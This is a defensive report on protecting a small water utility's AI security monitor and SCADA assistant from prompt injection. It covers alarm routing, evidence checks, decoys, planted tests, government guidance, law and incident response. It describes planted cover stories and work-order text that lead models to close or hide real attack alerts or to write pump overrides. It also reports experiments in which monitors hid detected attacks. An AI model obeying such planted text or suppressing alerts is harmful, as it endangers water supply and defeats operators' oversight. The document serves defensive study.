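Under the strictest design, the monitor can move an alert up the queue but can't move it down or close it. Detection software gives each alert a priority by fixed rules, the model proposes its own, and the system uses the higher of the two:

final priority = max(priority from the rules, priority from the model)

Suppose Eastmere's rules rate a login from an unknown address as medium, and a planted note about a contractor leads the model to rate it low. The alert stays at medium. The attacker is no better off than at a utility with no AI monitor, unless the model would have raised the rating without the note.

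The main drawback is that staff still have to read every alert. An attacker could also exploit the rule by planting text that makes dozens of harmless alerts look severe, which would hide the real one. Limiting how many alerts the model can raise per shift would help, but an attacker could then try to use up that limit.

The closest test is *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026), which applied fixed rules to a model's rating of a security alert. Evidence that someone has misused a privileged account forces the rating to "critical". Signs of an attack on a valuable computer, such as one in the finance department, force it to "high". The second rule can also lower a "critical" rating to "high", so the design isn't raise-only.

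The table shows the percentage of 64 attacked cases that each model rated wrongly.

| Model | No defence | Best existing filter | StateFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4 | 20.3 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56.3 | 39.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6 | 31.3 | 4.7 |

These figures include mistakes that the models would have made without an attack. In 21.9 per cent of cases, Claude was right on clean evidence but wrong once the planted text was present, and StateFence cut that share to 4.7 per cent. StateFence also removes suspicious text before the model reads the evidence, so the results don't show how much the rules contribute. The rules look for word patterns that Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote by hand, and might miss an attack described in other words.

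### Sending severe alerts to a person

A less strict design lets the model close minor alerts but uses fixed rules to send severe ones to a person. In the version Canale built for his simulated company, software combines the suspicious signals about each person, device or account into a risk score. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more go to an analyst without passing through the model, as do certain rare and severe signals. The model decides the rest, and can close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

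In three simulated runs, the detection software found 127 attacks. Limits on what Gemini 4 could hide ensured that 102 of them reached analysts. Gemini 4 could have hidden the other 25 but hid none, and it cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In Canale's earlier tests, models without these limits hid between 31 and 44 per cent of detected attacks. But in three new runs, Gemini 4 hid four attacks even with the limits.

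Canale also let an attacker write cover stories for seven of the attacks, with four rounds of feedback. None of the seven was completely hidden. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but both attacks had also set off an alert that the attacker couldn't influence. This was largely due to the detection software, which links evidence about connected accounts and devices and so raises several alerts for one attack. In one run, replacing simpler detection software with this software raised the share of attacks reaching analysts from 37 to 67 per cent, with the same model and the same number of false alerts.

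Requiring high confidence is a weak safeguard on its own. A small model that Canale trained for the job gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 and hid 15 of the 25 attacks it was allowed to decide. Fixed rules often miss attacks they weren't tuned on. The whole system found 88 per cent of attacks of the kinds its rules were tuned on but only 17 per cent of other kinds, so a utility that relies on such rules has to keep adding to them.

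Eastmere's list could be short, because few events on its network are both severe and routine. It might include any change to a PLC's program, any new account with engineering rights, and any login to SCADA from outside.

### An alarm path that bypasses the model

In a safe arrangement, ordinary software sends Eastmere's low-level alarm to the operator's screen and the on-call worker's phone, with a copy to the AI monitor. The monitor can add an explanation but can't hold the alarm back. The arrangement becomes unsafe if the utility shows operators only the alarms the monitor selects, or lets the monitor decide whether to phone someone at night.

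An example shows how much time is at stake. Suppose Eastmere's tank can hold 5,000 cubic metres and the utility has set the low-level alarm at 30 per cent, slightly below the 2-metre alarm level in the earlier examples. One night the pump trips and won't restart. The tank is 55 per cent full, with 2,750 cubic metres of water, and customers are using 400 cubic metres an hour.

- The alarm comes after (2,750 − 1,500) ÷ 400 ≈ 3.1 hours.
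- The tank is empty after 2,750 ÷ 400 ≈ 6.9 hours.

Staff have almost four hours to get the pump running if the alarm reaches the operator. But if the operator sees only the AI summary, and planted text has kept the alarm out of it, the first warning may be a call from a customer with no water.

An independent check limits the damage from a suppressed alarm. Suppose someone reads the tank's level and the pump's state every four hours without using the AI monitor. In the worst case, the pump trips just after a check, and the next check finds the tank 23 per cent full, with about 2.9 hours of water left. With checks every eight hours, the tank could be empty for more than an hour before anyone looked. If the pump is equally likely to trip at any moment between these eight-hour checks, the tank empties before the next check about 14 per cent of the time. If a crew then needs two hours to restart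 the pump, the tank empties before the restart about 39 per cent of the time.

The person doing the check also has to notice that the pump is off and the level is falling. Someone who checks only whether the tank is below 30 per cent would find nothing wrong three hours after the trip, and the tank would be empty before the next four-hourly check. Eastmere should base the interval between checks on its highest likely demand, because at 600 cubic metres an hour the tank lasts only 4.6 hours, and a four-hourly check could leave just 35 minutes before it is empty.

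An ordinary program could make the same check every minute and phone someone if the pump stays off while the level falls. This costs little, but it depends on the gauge, so Eastmere would still need a second gauge or regular visits to the tank.

Neither Canale nor Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested plant alarms, so the case for a separate path rests on how SCADA works.

### Showing the original record

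Operators can catch a misleading summary more easily if they can see what it is based on. The screen can show the original log line or alarm beside each statement, along with the system that recorded it and which parts an outsider could have written. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping this information visible throughout, but they did not test whether it helps analysts.

The record should appear beside the statement, not behind a link. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which explanations sometimes made people rely too much on AI advice, but reduced this over-reliance when checking the advice was easy compared with doing the whole task alone.

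When a summary leaves out an event, there is no statement to put the event's record next to. Software can fix this by adding a list of every alert and alarm the summary doesn't mention. At Eastmere that list would usually be short, but after a storm it might have hundreds of entries, and a tired operator could skip it.

### Making the monitor prove that an alert is harmless

Pandey and Bhujang also propose requiring a model to cite specific fields whenever it judges an alert harmless. Software can then check the citation and keep the alert open if the check fails.

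Suppose Eastmere's monitor attributes a late login to a contractor. The browser-name field shouldn't count as evidence, since outsiders control it. A work order should count only if it exists in the maintenance system and names the same person, computer and hours. This means more paperwork, since a genuine contractor without a work order will leave an alert that someone has to investigate.

The software has to check that the cited record supports the conclusion, not just that the record exists. In Canale's tests, every event the models cited was in their evidence. For real attacks, more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack, yet the models still closed many of those alerts. Checking for support is possible with a work order but much harder with a claim that some traffic "looks routine".

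*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that requires more evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a person. One agent collects evidence and commits to a decision. A second agent, which doesn't share the first's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third then decides or asks for more evidence.

The test used 1,247 alerts from a recorded network, 225 of them from an attack. Five common agent designs each missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. Four of the five dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts when their searches returned nothing, although an empty search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking a model to review its own work made the results worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

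The new design missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other designs. But anyone who knew the test set could have separated its alerts easily. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a fixed rule that passed on every alert from those two would have missed only five attack alerts. The attacks also weren't written to mislead a language model. Requiring evidence reduced ordinary mistakes, but its effect on false explanations planted by attackers has not been measured.

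### Investigating with a decoy

A decoy removes the need to judge whether an alert is harmless, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch the decoy. In July 2026, Manivannan and Alharthi described a system built around a folder in Amazon's cloud storage, which they named like a company's financial archive and filled with fake files. When someone opens the folder, an AI agent investigates and writes a report, but it does not decide whether the visit deserves attention.

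The system also limits what the model can conclude from text the visitor wrote. It groups events into visits by network address, access key, account and storage folder, all of which Amazon records. The grouping doesn't depend on file names or browser names, so an intruder can't use them to make one visit look like several.

The model that writes the report receives only the evidence the agent collected. If a fact is missing, the prompt leaves out that field, because a model may invent a plausible value for a blank one. Every name, time and count in the report must match something in the evidence. Software also draws a diagram of the attack using only recorded fields.

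Manivannan and Alharthi staged ten intrusions. The system reconstructed nine completely, and the researchers found no unsupported claims in any of the ten reports. In the remaining case, the intruder waited 20 minutes between listing the files and taking one. The system starts a new incident after 15 minutes without activity, so it reported two incidents, and a real intruder could cause the same split by waiting.

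The results don't show that the system resists prompt injection, because none of the staged intrusions contained planted instructions. Manivannan and Alharthi specified further protections, such as shortening text from the visitor and marking it as data, but had not yet built them. They also scored the reports themselves and did not compare the system with any alternative.

The rule about evidence would still allow some false claims. If an intruder requests a file whose name describes the visit as an approved audit, that name becomes part of the recorded evidence, and a report could repeat the claim without inventing anything. The system would have to present the name as text from the visitor and check the claim against the company's own list of audits.

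Eastmere could place a folder of fake SCADA backups on its office network. It would cost little and raise few false alerts. But an intruder who recognises the decoy, or never finds it, won't trigger an alert, so Eastmere would still need its other alerts.

### Would such a monitor still save work?

Utilities buy AI monitors to reduce the number of alerts, and a monitor that can never dismiss one saves much less work. An unfiltered queue can also make it easier for attackers to go unnoticed. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope with a constant stream of low-value alerts by switching off whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too much on their tools' scores.

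*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft of the company's own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails, involving 167 security analysts. When the agent hid the emails it judged harmless, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 per cent of that gain came from not having to read the hidden emails. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts but still went through the whole queue took about as long per email as those who worked without it.

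Keeping people in the process doesn't fully solve the problem either, because they tend to accept automated advice. Bono's agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so he added some false verdicts.

| Type of email | Errors with the agent's verdict | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent's verdict is "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, but the agent's verdict is "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

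In the first row, analysts who saw a false reassurance missed far more attacks. They had been told such verdicts were correct 95 per cent of the time, so trusting them was reasonable. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance.

Experience may give some protection against over-reliance on AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance was much weaker or absent when experts did their usual kind of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on easy identification tasks. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60 per cent lower in the academy group. But Bono's participants were also professionals, and many still accepted the false reassurance, though a water operator who knows the tank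 well might do better.

Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the emails that the agent has dismissed. His figures also support showing those emails without the agent's verdict, since analysts who didn't see the verdict caught 83 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent would have dismissed.

A utility can also reduce analysts' workload without letting a model dismiss individual alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite DeepCASE, a system that groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge each group at once. It reduced analysts' work by about 90 per cent in its developers' own evaluation. However, analysts will miss an attack if the system places it in a group already marked harmless.

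Control engineers have older methods for managing alarms. They review each alarm and remove those that require no action from the operator. They write fixed logic for predictable cases, such as blocking a low-flow alarm while staff have deliberately stopped the pump. An operator can also shelve a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it returns. Engineers can test all of this in advance, and text in a work order can't change it. An AI monitor could suggest which alarms to remove and leave the decision to an engineer.

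A small utility like Eastmere may have so few alerts that its monitor never needs to close any, but a large utility will probably want its monitor to close some. Under Canale's limits, the monitor still removed two thirds of the false alerts, so a monitor can be useful without full authority to close alerts.

### Sampling and planted tests

If an AI monitor can dismiss alerts, staff need to know how often it is wrong. To check, ordinary software can pick dismissed alerts at random for a person to review. The software should mix them into the normal queue and hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has decided. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduced over-reliance.

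Reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts is unlikely to catch a rare attack. If one dismissed alert in 10,000 is part of an attack, a sample of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. Sampling is more useful for finding common mistakes, such as treating any mention of maintenance as a reason to dismiss an alert. A utility could improve its chances of finding an attack by sampling more heavily from dismissals that rely on text an outsider could have written.

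Staff can test a monitor without waiting for a real attack by planting harmless imitations of an intrusion, such as failed logins from a test computer, and checking whether the monitor reports them. Some tests should include a cover story like those in Canale's experiments. If a monitor suppresses 10 per cent of such events, 20 independent tests have an 88 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If it reports all the events in 30 such tests, its suppression rate for events like these is probably below 10 per cent.

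Canale treats simulated attacks as a nightly test of the whole detection system. In his simulation, the main results on a fresh run stayed close to their reference values, so a large change would suggest a fault. *REFINE* (2026) uses known examples earlier in the process, to tune an AI system to close as many false alerts as possible while missing none of the high-risk alerts in a chosen set. This condition is sensible, but a perfect score on 50 high-risk alerts would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent.

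Planted tests take staff time and carry some risk. The monitor must not have access to the list of tests, or the model may recognise them. An intruder might also disguise an attack as a test, so only a person who has checked the list should close an alert as a test. Tests of alarms should use a separate test tag, because a faked low reading on the tag that controls Eastmere's pump would make the PLC start the pump.

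## What do the authorities tell utilities to do, and can utilities do it?

Government security agencies have published two joint guides that apply to AI in utilities, one on AI in OT in December 2025 and one on AI agents in May 2026. Together, the guides recommend many of the protections that have worked in experiments, especially limits on what a model can do. But they are not legally binding, and a water company with two technical staff could not follow all of the advice.

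### The December 2025 guide: AI in OT

The guide from CISA and ASD's ACSC has four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI, decide whether a job in OT needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Under the second principle, they should check whether an established tool would do the job before buying something newer and more complex. For example, a utility doesn't need a language model to get a phone call when its tank is low.

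The guide mentions prompt injection only once, as an example in a table of risks. The table refers readers to sections on secure development, integration with OT, and testing, but none describes how to test for prompt injection. Several of the guide's general controls would still limit what an injection could achieve.

**Data flows.** The agencies prefer designs that push data from the OT network to the AI system, with no permanent connection back in. Eastmere's write tool needs a connection back in, so following this advice would disable it. An attacker's text could still reach the model in the data that leaves the plant.

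Operators should test the AI on separate equipment first, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in the live plant.

**Human oversight.** The agencies say operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log its inputs and outputs, and limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They warn that when an AI system has direct control, a problem can grow before anyone notices. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary machine. An investigator at Eastmere could then tell the assistant's commands from an operator's, and the PLC or a policy gate could apply stricter rules to the assistant.

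**Failsafes and incident plans.** Every process that uses AI needs a way to switch back to conventional automation or manual control, and a threshold for doing so. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. Incident plans should cover attacks on the AI system and ordinary failures.

The guide's strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies' reason is that the models are unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. Prompt injection is another reason, since an attacker may be able to choose the false information.

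The guide defines safety as physical safety but doesn't define a safety decision. Deciding whether a low-level alarm justifies waking someone at night is surely a safety decision. Lowering the pump's start level to save electricity is harder to classify, because it could leave too little water for firefighting. Eastmere could settle such cases by treating any change as a safety decision if a wrong value could injure someone or cut off customers.

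### The May 2026 guide: AI agents

The second guide, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December guide for governance in OT. Both guides are relevant to Eastmere's assistant because it runs on the office network and writes to the plant.

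The guide groups the risks into five categories. The examples from Eastmere are additions.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | Example at Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | The assistant can write to every tag, though staff use it only to stop the pump |
| Design and configuration | Weak setup leaves openings, such as permissions that software checks only at start-up | The assistant can still write after the maintenance work ends |
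| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | The assistant follows an instruction in a work order |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents, tools and data sources | A weather tool passes instructions to the assistant |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace why an agent acted | SCADA shows that the pump stopped, but nobody kept the text the model read |

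Prompt injection gets more attention here than in the December guide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe attacks through phishing emails and web searches, and warn that tools can send instructions back to the model. They recommend injection filters, input checks, and a clear instruction hierarchy. But they say input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks, which fits the evidence that adaptive attackers get past most filters.

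The advice on privilege would limit the damage more. The agencies recommend "never granting it broad or unrestricted access" and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent should have the minimum access its task requires, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions. Software should check the agent's authorisation at every request, which is what a policy gate does. Read literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks would rule out Eastmere's write tool, because stopping a town's only supply pump is hard to describe as low-risk. The December guide leaves more room for such a tool if a person stays involved.

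The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action, and they say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Tests by Hossain and colleagues showed that approval is a weak protection by itself, but the guide treats it as one of several overlapping controls.

The guide also says that agents should not have write access to logs, and any request to delete logs should wait for a person to review it. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

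These rules protect the stored record, but an AI monitor can hide an intrusion by leaving it out of a summary, without changing the log. Two other recommendations address that problem more directly. One is to use independent monitoring to compare agents' reports with system logs, and the other is to require agents to show where the main points of an answer came from.

The agencies don't tell organisations to avoid AI. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still encouraged organisations to use agents for cyber defence, starting with lower-risk jobs. It asked them to keep the ability to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

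### What the law requires in the United States

Following the December guide is voluntary, but other rules are binding. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computer systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. An AI assistant that can stop a pump would reasonably belong in that assessment. Operators of the bulk power grid must follow cybersecurity standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

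A new federal duty to report cyber incidents is also close. CISA's proposed rule would give covered organisations 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The final rule went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026. It will probably take effect in early 2027 and exempt many small businesses, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

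The duty to report depends on an incident's effects, such as serious harm to safety or major disruption, so the rule could cover prompt injection without naming it. An injection that cut off a town's water would probably qualify. The rule may produce little information about failed attempts, because utilities probably would not have to report an injection that a gate blocked.

Reporting can itself be a burden. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

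### What the law requires in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, these are AI systems intended as safety components. Its *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* defines a safety component as a system that directly protects the infrastructure, people or property but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example, and excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes".

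The duties for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law that changed the date took effect on 27 July 2026.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, describes two limits on who has to comply. The duties cover a system only if the government has designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same product may be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small neighbour. Systems already in use before December 2027 are also exempt, unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

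The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of systems on each side of the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI used as a pressure sensor in drinking-water distribution | AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline while separate safety systems keep working |
| AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | AI that monitors a power grid's networks only for cyber threats |
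| AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | AI that detects grid anomalies for an operator to check |

The two examples in the last row are similar enough that an operator could struggle to tell which applies. They come from the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

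If Eastmere were in the EU and its government had designated it a critical entity, its AI monitor would probably fall outside the high-risk class as long as SCADA delivered alarms separately. If staff received alarms only through the monitor, it would look much more like a safety component. The assistant might also be exempt from the high-risk duties, because systems that only inform staff or improve efficiency are excluded. The classification depends on whether a system is meant to protect the plant, not on how much damage it could do if an attacker manipulated it.

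The Commission also gives little weight to attacks that suppress warnings. It excludes an AI system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages, partly because a wrong warning would not cause an outage. But an attacker may want the system to give no warning. The Commission's other reason is that the grid can operate safely without the system, which becomes less convincing if operators come to rely on it.

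Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs, including through inputs designed to cause model errors. This wording is broad enough to cover prompt injection, though the article doesn't use the term. The EU's NIS2 directive also requires many water and energy companies to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents, whether or not they use AI.

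### A short list for a small utility

Many small water utilities have one to three technical staff and depend on vendors for anything beyond routine work. The May guide lists more than 100 recommended practices, about 60 of them in the parts written for vendors and operators. If each took a day to set up, those 60 would take one person about three months. Some, such as continuous monitoring and regular attack exercises, would also require ongoing work. Neither guide ranks its recommendations or offers a shorter list for small operators.

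Fortunately, some of the most effective measures need little labour. Eastmere can decide not to install a write tool without knowing anything about how language models work, while testing the model's resistance to an adaptive attacker would require specialists. A utility like Eastmere could work in this order:

1. **Take controllers off the public internet and replace default passwords.** Attackers used exposed controllers to disrupt water systems in 2026, while no confirmed injection against a utility's AI system is public. Putting this step ahead of AI security is an inference from that record.
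2. **List every AI function and turn off those nobody needs.** CISA and ASD’s ACSC recommend an inventory of AI components and contracts that let the operator disable AI features. The list should include functions that arrived with updates to existing software.
3. **Keep AI systems read-only.** This follows from both guides' advice on access and control, and it prevented most unsafe actions in the tests by Shayoni and colleagues.
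4. **Send alarms to people without passing them through a model.** This is an inference from how SCADA works. It also addresses the December guide's warning that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed.
5. **Practise running the plant without AI.** The December guide recommends keeping manual skills and checking AI output against other sensors.
6. **Save what the AI reads and does.** Both guides recommend logs of inputs and actions, and the May guide says agents should not be able to change them.

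The order could vary by utility. If Eastmere's assistant can already write to the pump, Eastmere should remove that access at once, which may take only minutes. A utility that still wants a write tool after completing the list should put a policy gate in front of the tool and test the gate on equipment that doesn't supply customers.

### Questions for a vendor

A small utility can't inspect a vendor's model, so most of what it knows about the product comes from the vendor's answers and the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to demand explicit details of AI features. One small customer has little bargaining power, but a group of utilities could send vendors the same questions and refuse to buy without answers. In the EU, McCann FitzGerald note that an operator can use its procurement documents to require a product to meet the high-risk duties, without telling the vendor that the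 operator is a critical entity.

| Question | What a good answer contains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI functions does the product include, and can we disable each one? | A complete list, with controls that the utility holds | CISA and ASD’s ACSC |
| Where does the model run, and does it need a constant internet connection? | The location, every outside connection, and rules on storing plant data and using it for training | CISA and ASD’s ACSC |
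| Will you tell us if you find that the AI gives improper advice or takes wrong actions? | A duty in the contract, with a deadline | CISA and ASD’s ACSC; the deadline is an inference |
| Which tools can write, and what software checks each call? | No write tools by default, and checks outside the model that also handle badly formed values | Australian Signals Directorate; tests by Aljumaily and colleagues |
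| Which text that the model reads could an outsider have written? | A list of fields and document sources | Inference from the log and document experiments |
| How often do injections succeed after repeated attempts? | A success rate for this product, the number of attempts, and results for false statements as well as commands | Inference from tests with adaptive attackers |
| Can we export everything the model read before it gave an answer or acted? | The full text and all tool calls, in a form staff can read | Inference from both guides' advice on logging |
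| Who can change the model, the tools or their descriptions? | Approved versions, and notice before each update | Australian Signals Directorate on approved tools; the notice is an inference |

The question about write tools matters most because those tools determine the worst an injection can do directly. If a vendor says that a person always approves changes, the utility should ask which software makes the change after approval, and whether it checks that the command matches what the person approved.

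A low attack success rate is less reassuring if the vendor measured it on the model alone. The utility's version may read different documents, have different tools, or use a cheaper model than the one the vendor tested.

### What to do when staff suspect an injection

Staff might suspect an injection when the assistant proposes something unrelated to their question, when a summary disagrees with SCADA's alarm list, or when a work order contains a sentence that seems to address an AI system. The guides ask utilities to prepare for attacks on AI systems but don't give a procedure for this one. The following steps combine their general advice with inferences from the experiments:

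1. **Check the plant without using the AI.** Read the SCADA alarms and a second gauge, or send someone to look. The December guide recommends alternative sensors for checking AI output.
2. **Cut off the AI's tools and return to normal controls.** Disable its SCADA account or write connection, and switch any process it runs to conventional automation or manual control. Both guides call for a fallback of this kind. Leave the session's records in place.
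3. **Undo harmful changes.** Look for overrides, altered setpoints and changed alarm limits, and restore values from a known good copy. Disconnecting the assistant does not clear an override that it has already written.
4. **Save the evidence.** Keep the full text the model read, its answers, its tool calls, the retrieved documents and its stored memory. Don't paste the suspicious text into another AI tool that can take actions. The need for the full text is an inference.
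5. **Review what the AI may have hidden.** A person should go through the original alerts and alarms from the time the suspicious text arrived. This is an inference from the suppression experiments.
6. **Remove the text everywhere.** Search the maintenance records, document index, email and the assistant's memory, including copies and summaries.
7. **Find out how the text got in, and report it.** A customer may have typed it into a public form, but an intruder may have edited a record from inside the network. Staff should call the vendor and whoever provides their security support, change any passwords that the intruder may have obtained, and check which reporting duties apply.
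8. **Restart in read-only mode.** Test the saved text on an isolated copy first, and repeat the test several times.

Restoring the plant comes before investigating because an investigation can take longer than the water in the tank will last. If an injected override keeps Eastmere's pump off when the tank falls to 3 metres, staff have about six hours before it is empty. If they spend four of those hours searching the maintenance records before clearing the override, the tank will be down to 1 metre, with only two hours of water left if the pump doesn't restart.

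Eastmere's two technical staff can't investigate and run the plant at the same time for long. One person could handle the first three steps while the other saves the records and calls the vendor. The utility should therefore write down in advance how to disable the AI's account, where its records are, and whom to call at night, and keep a paper copy in the control room.
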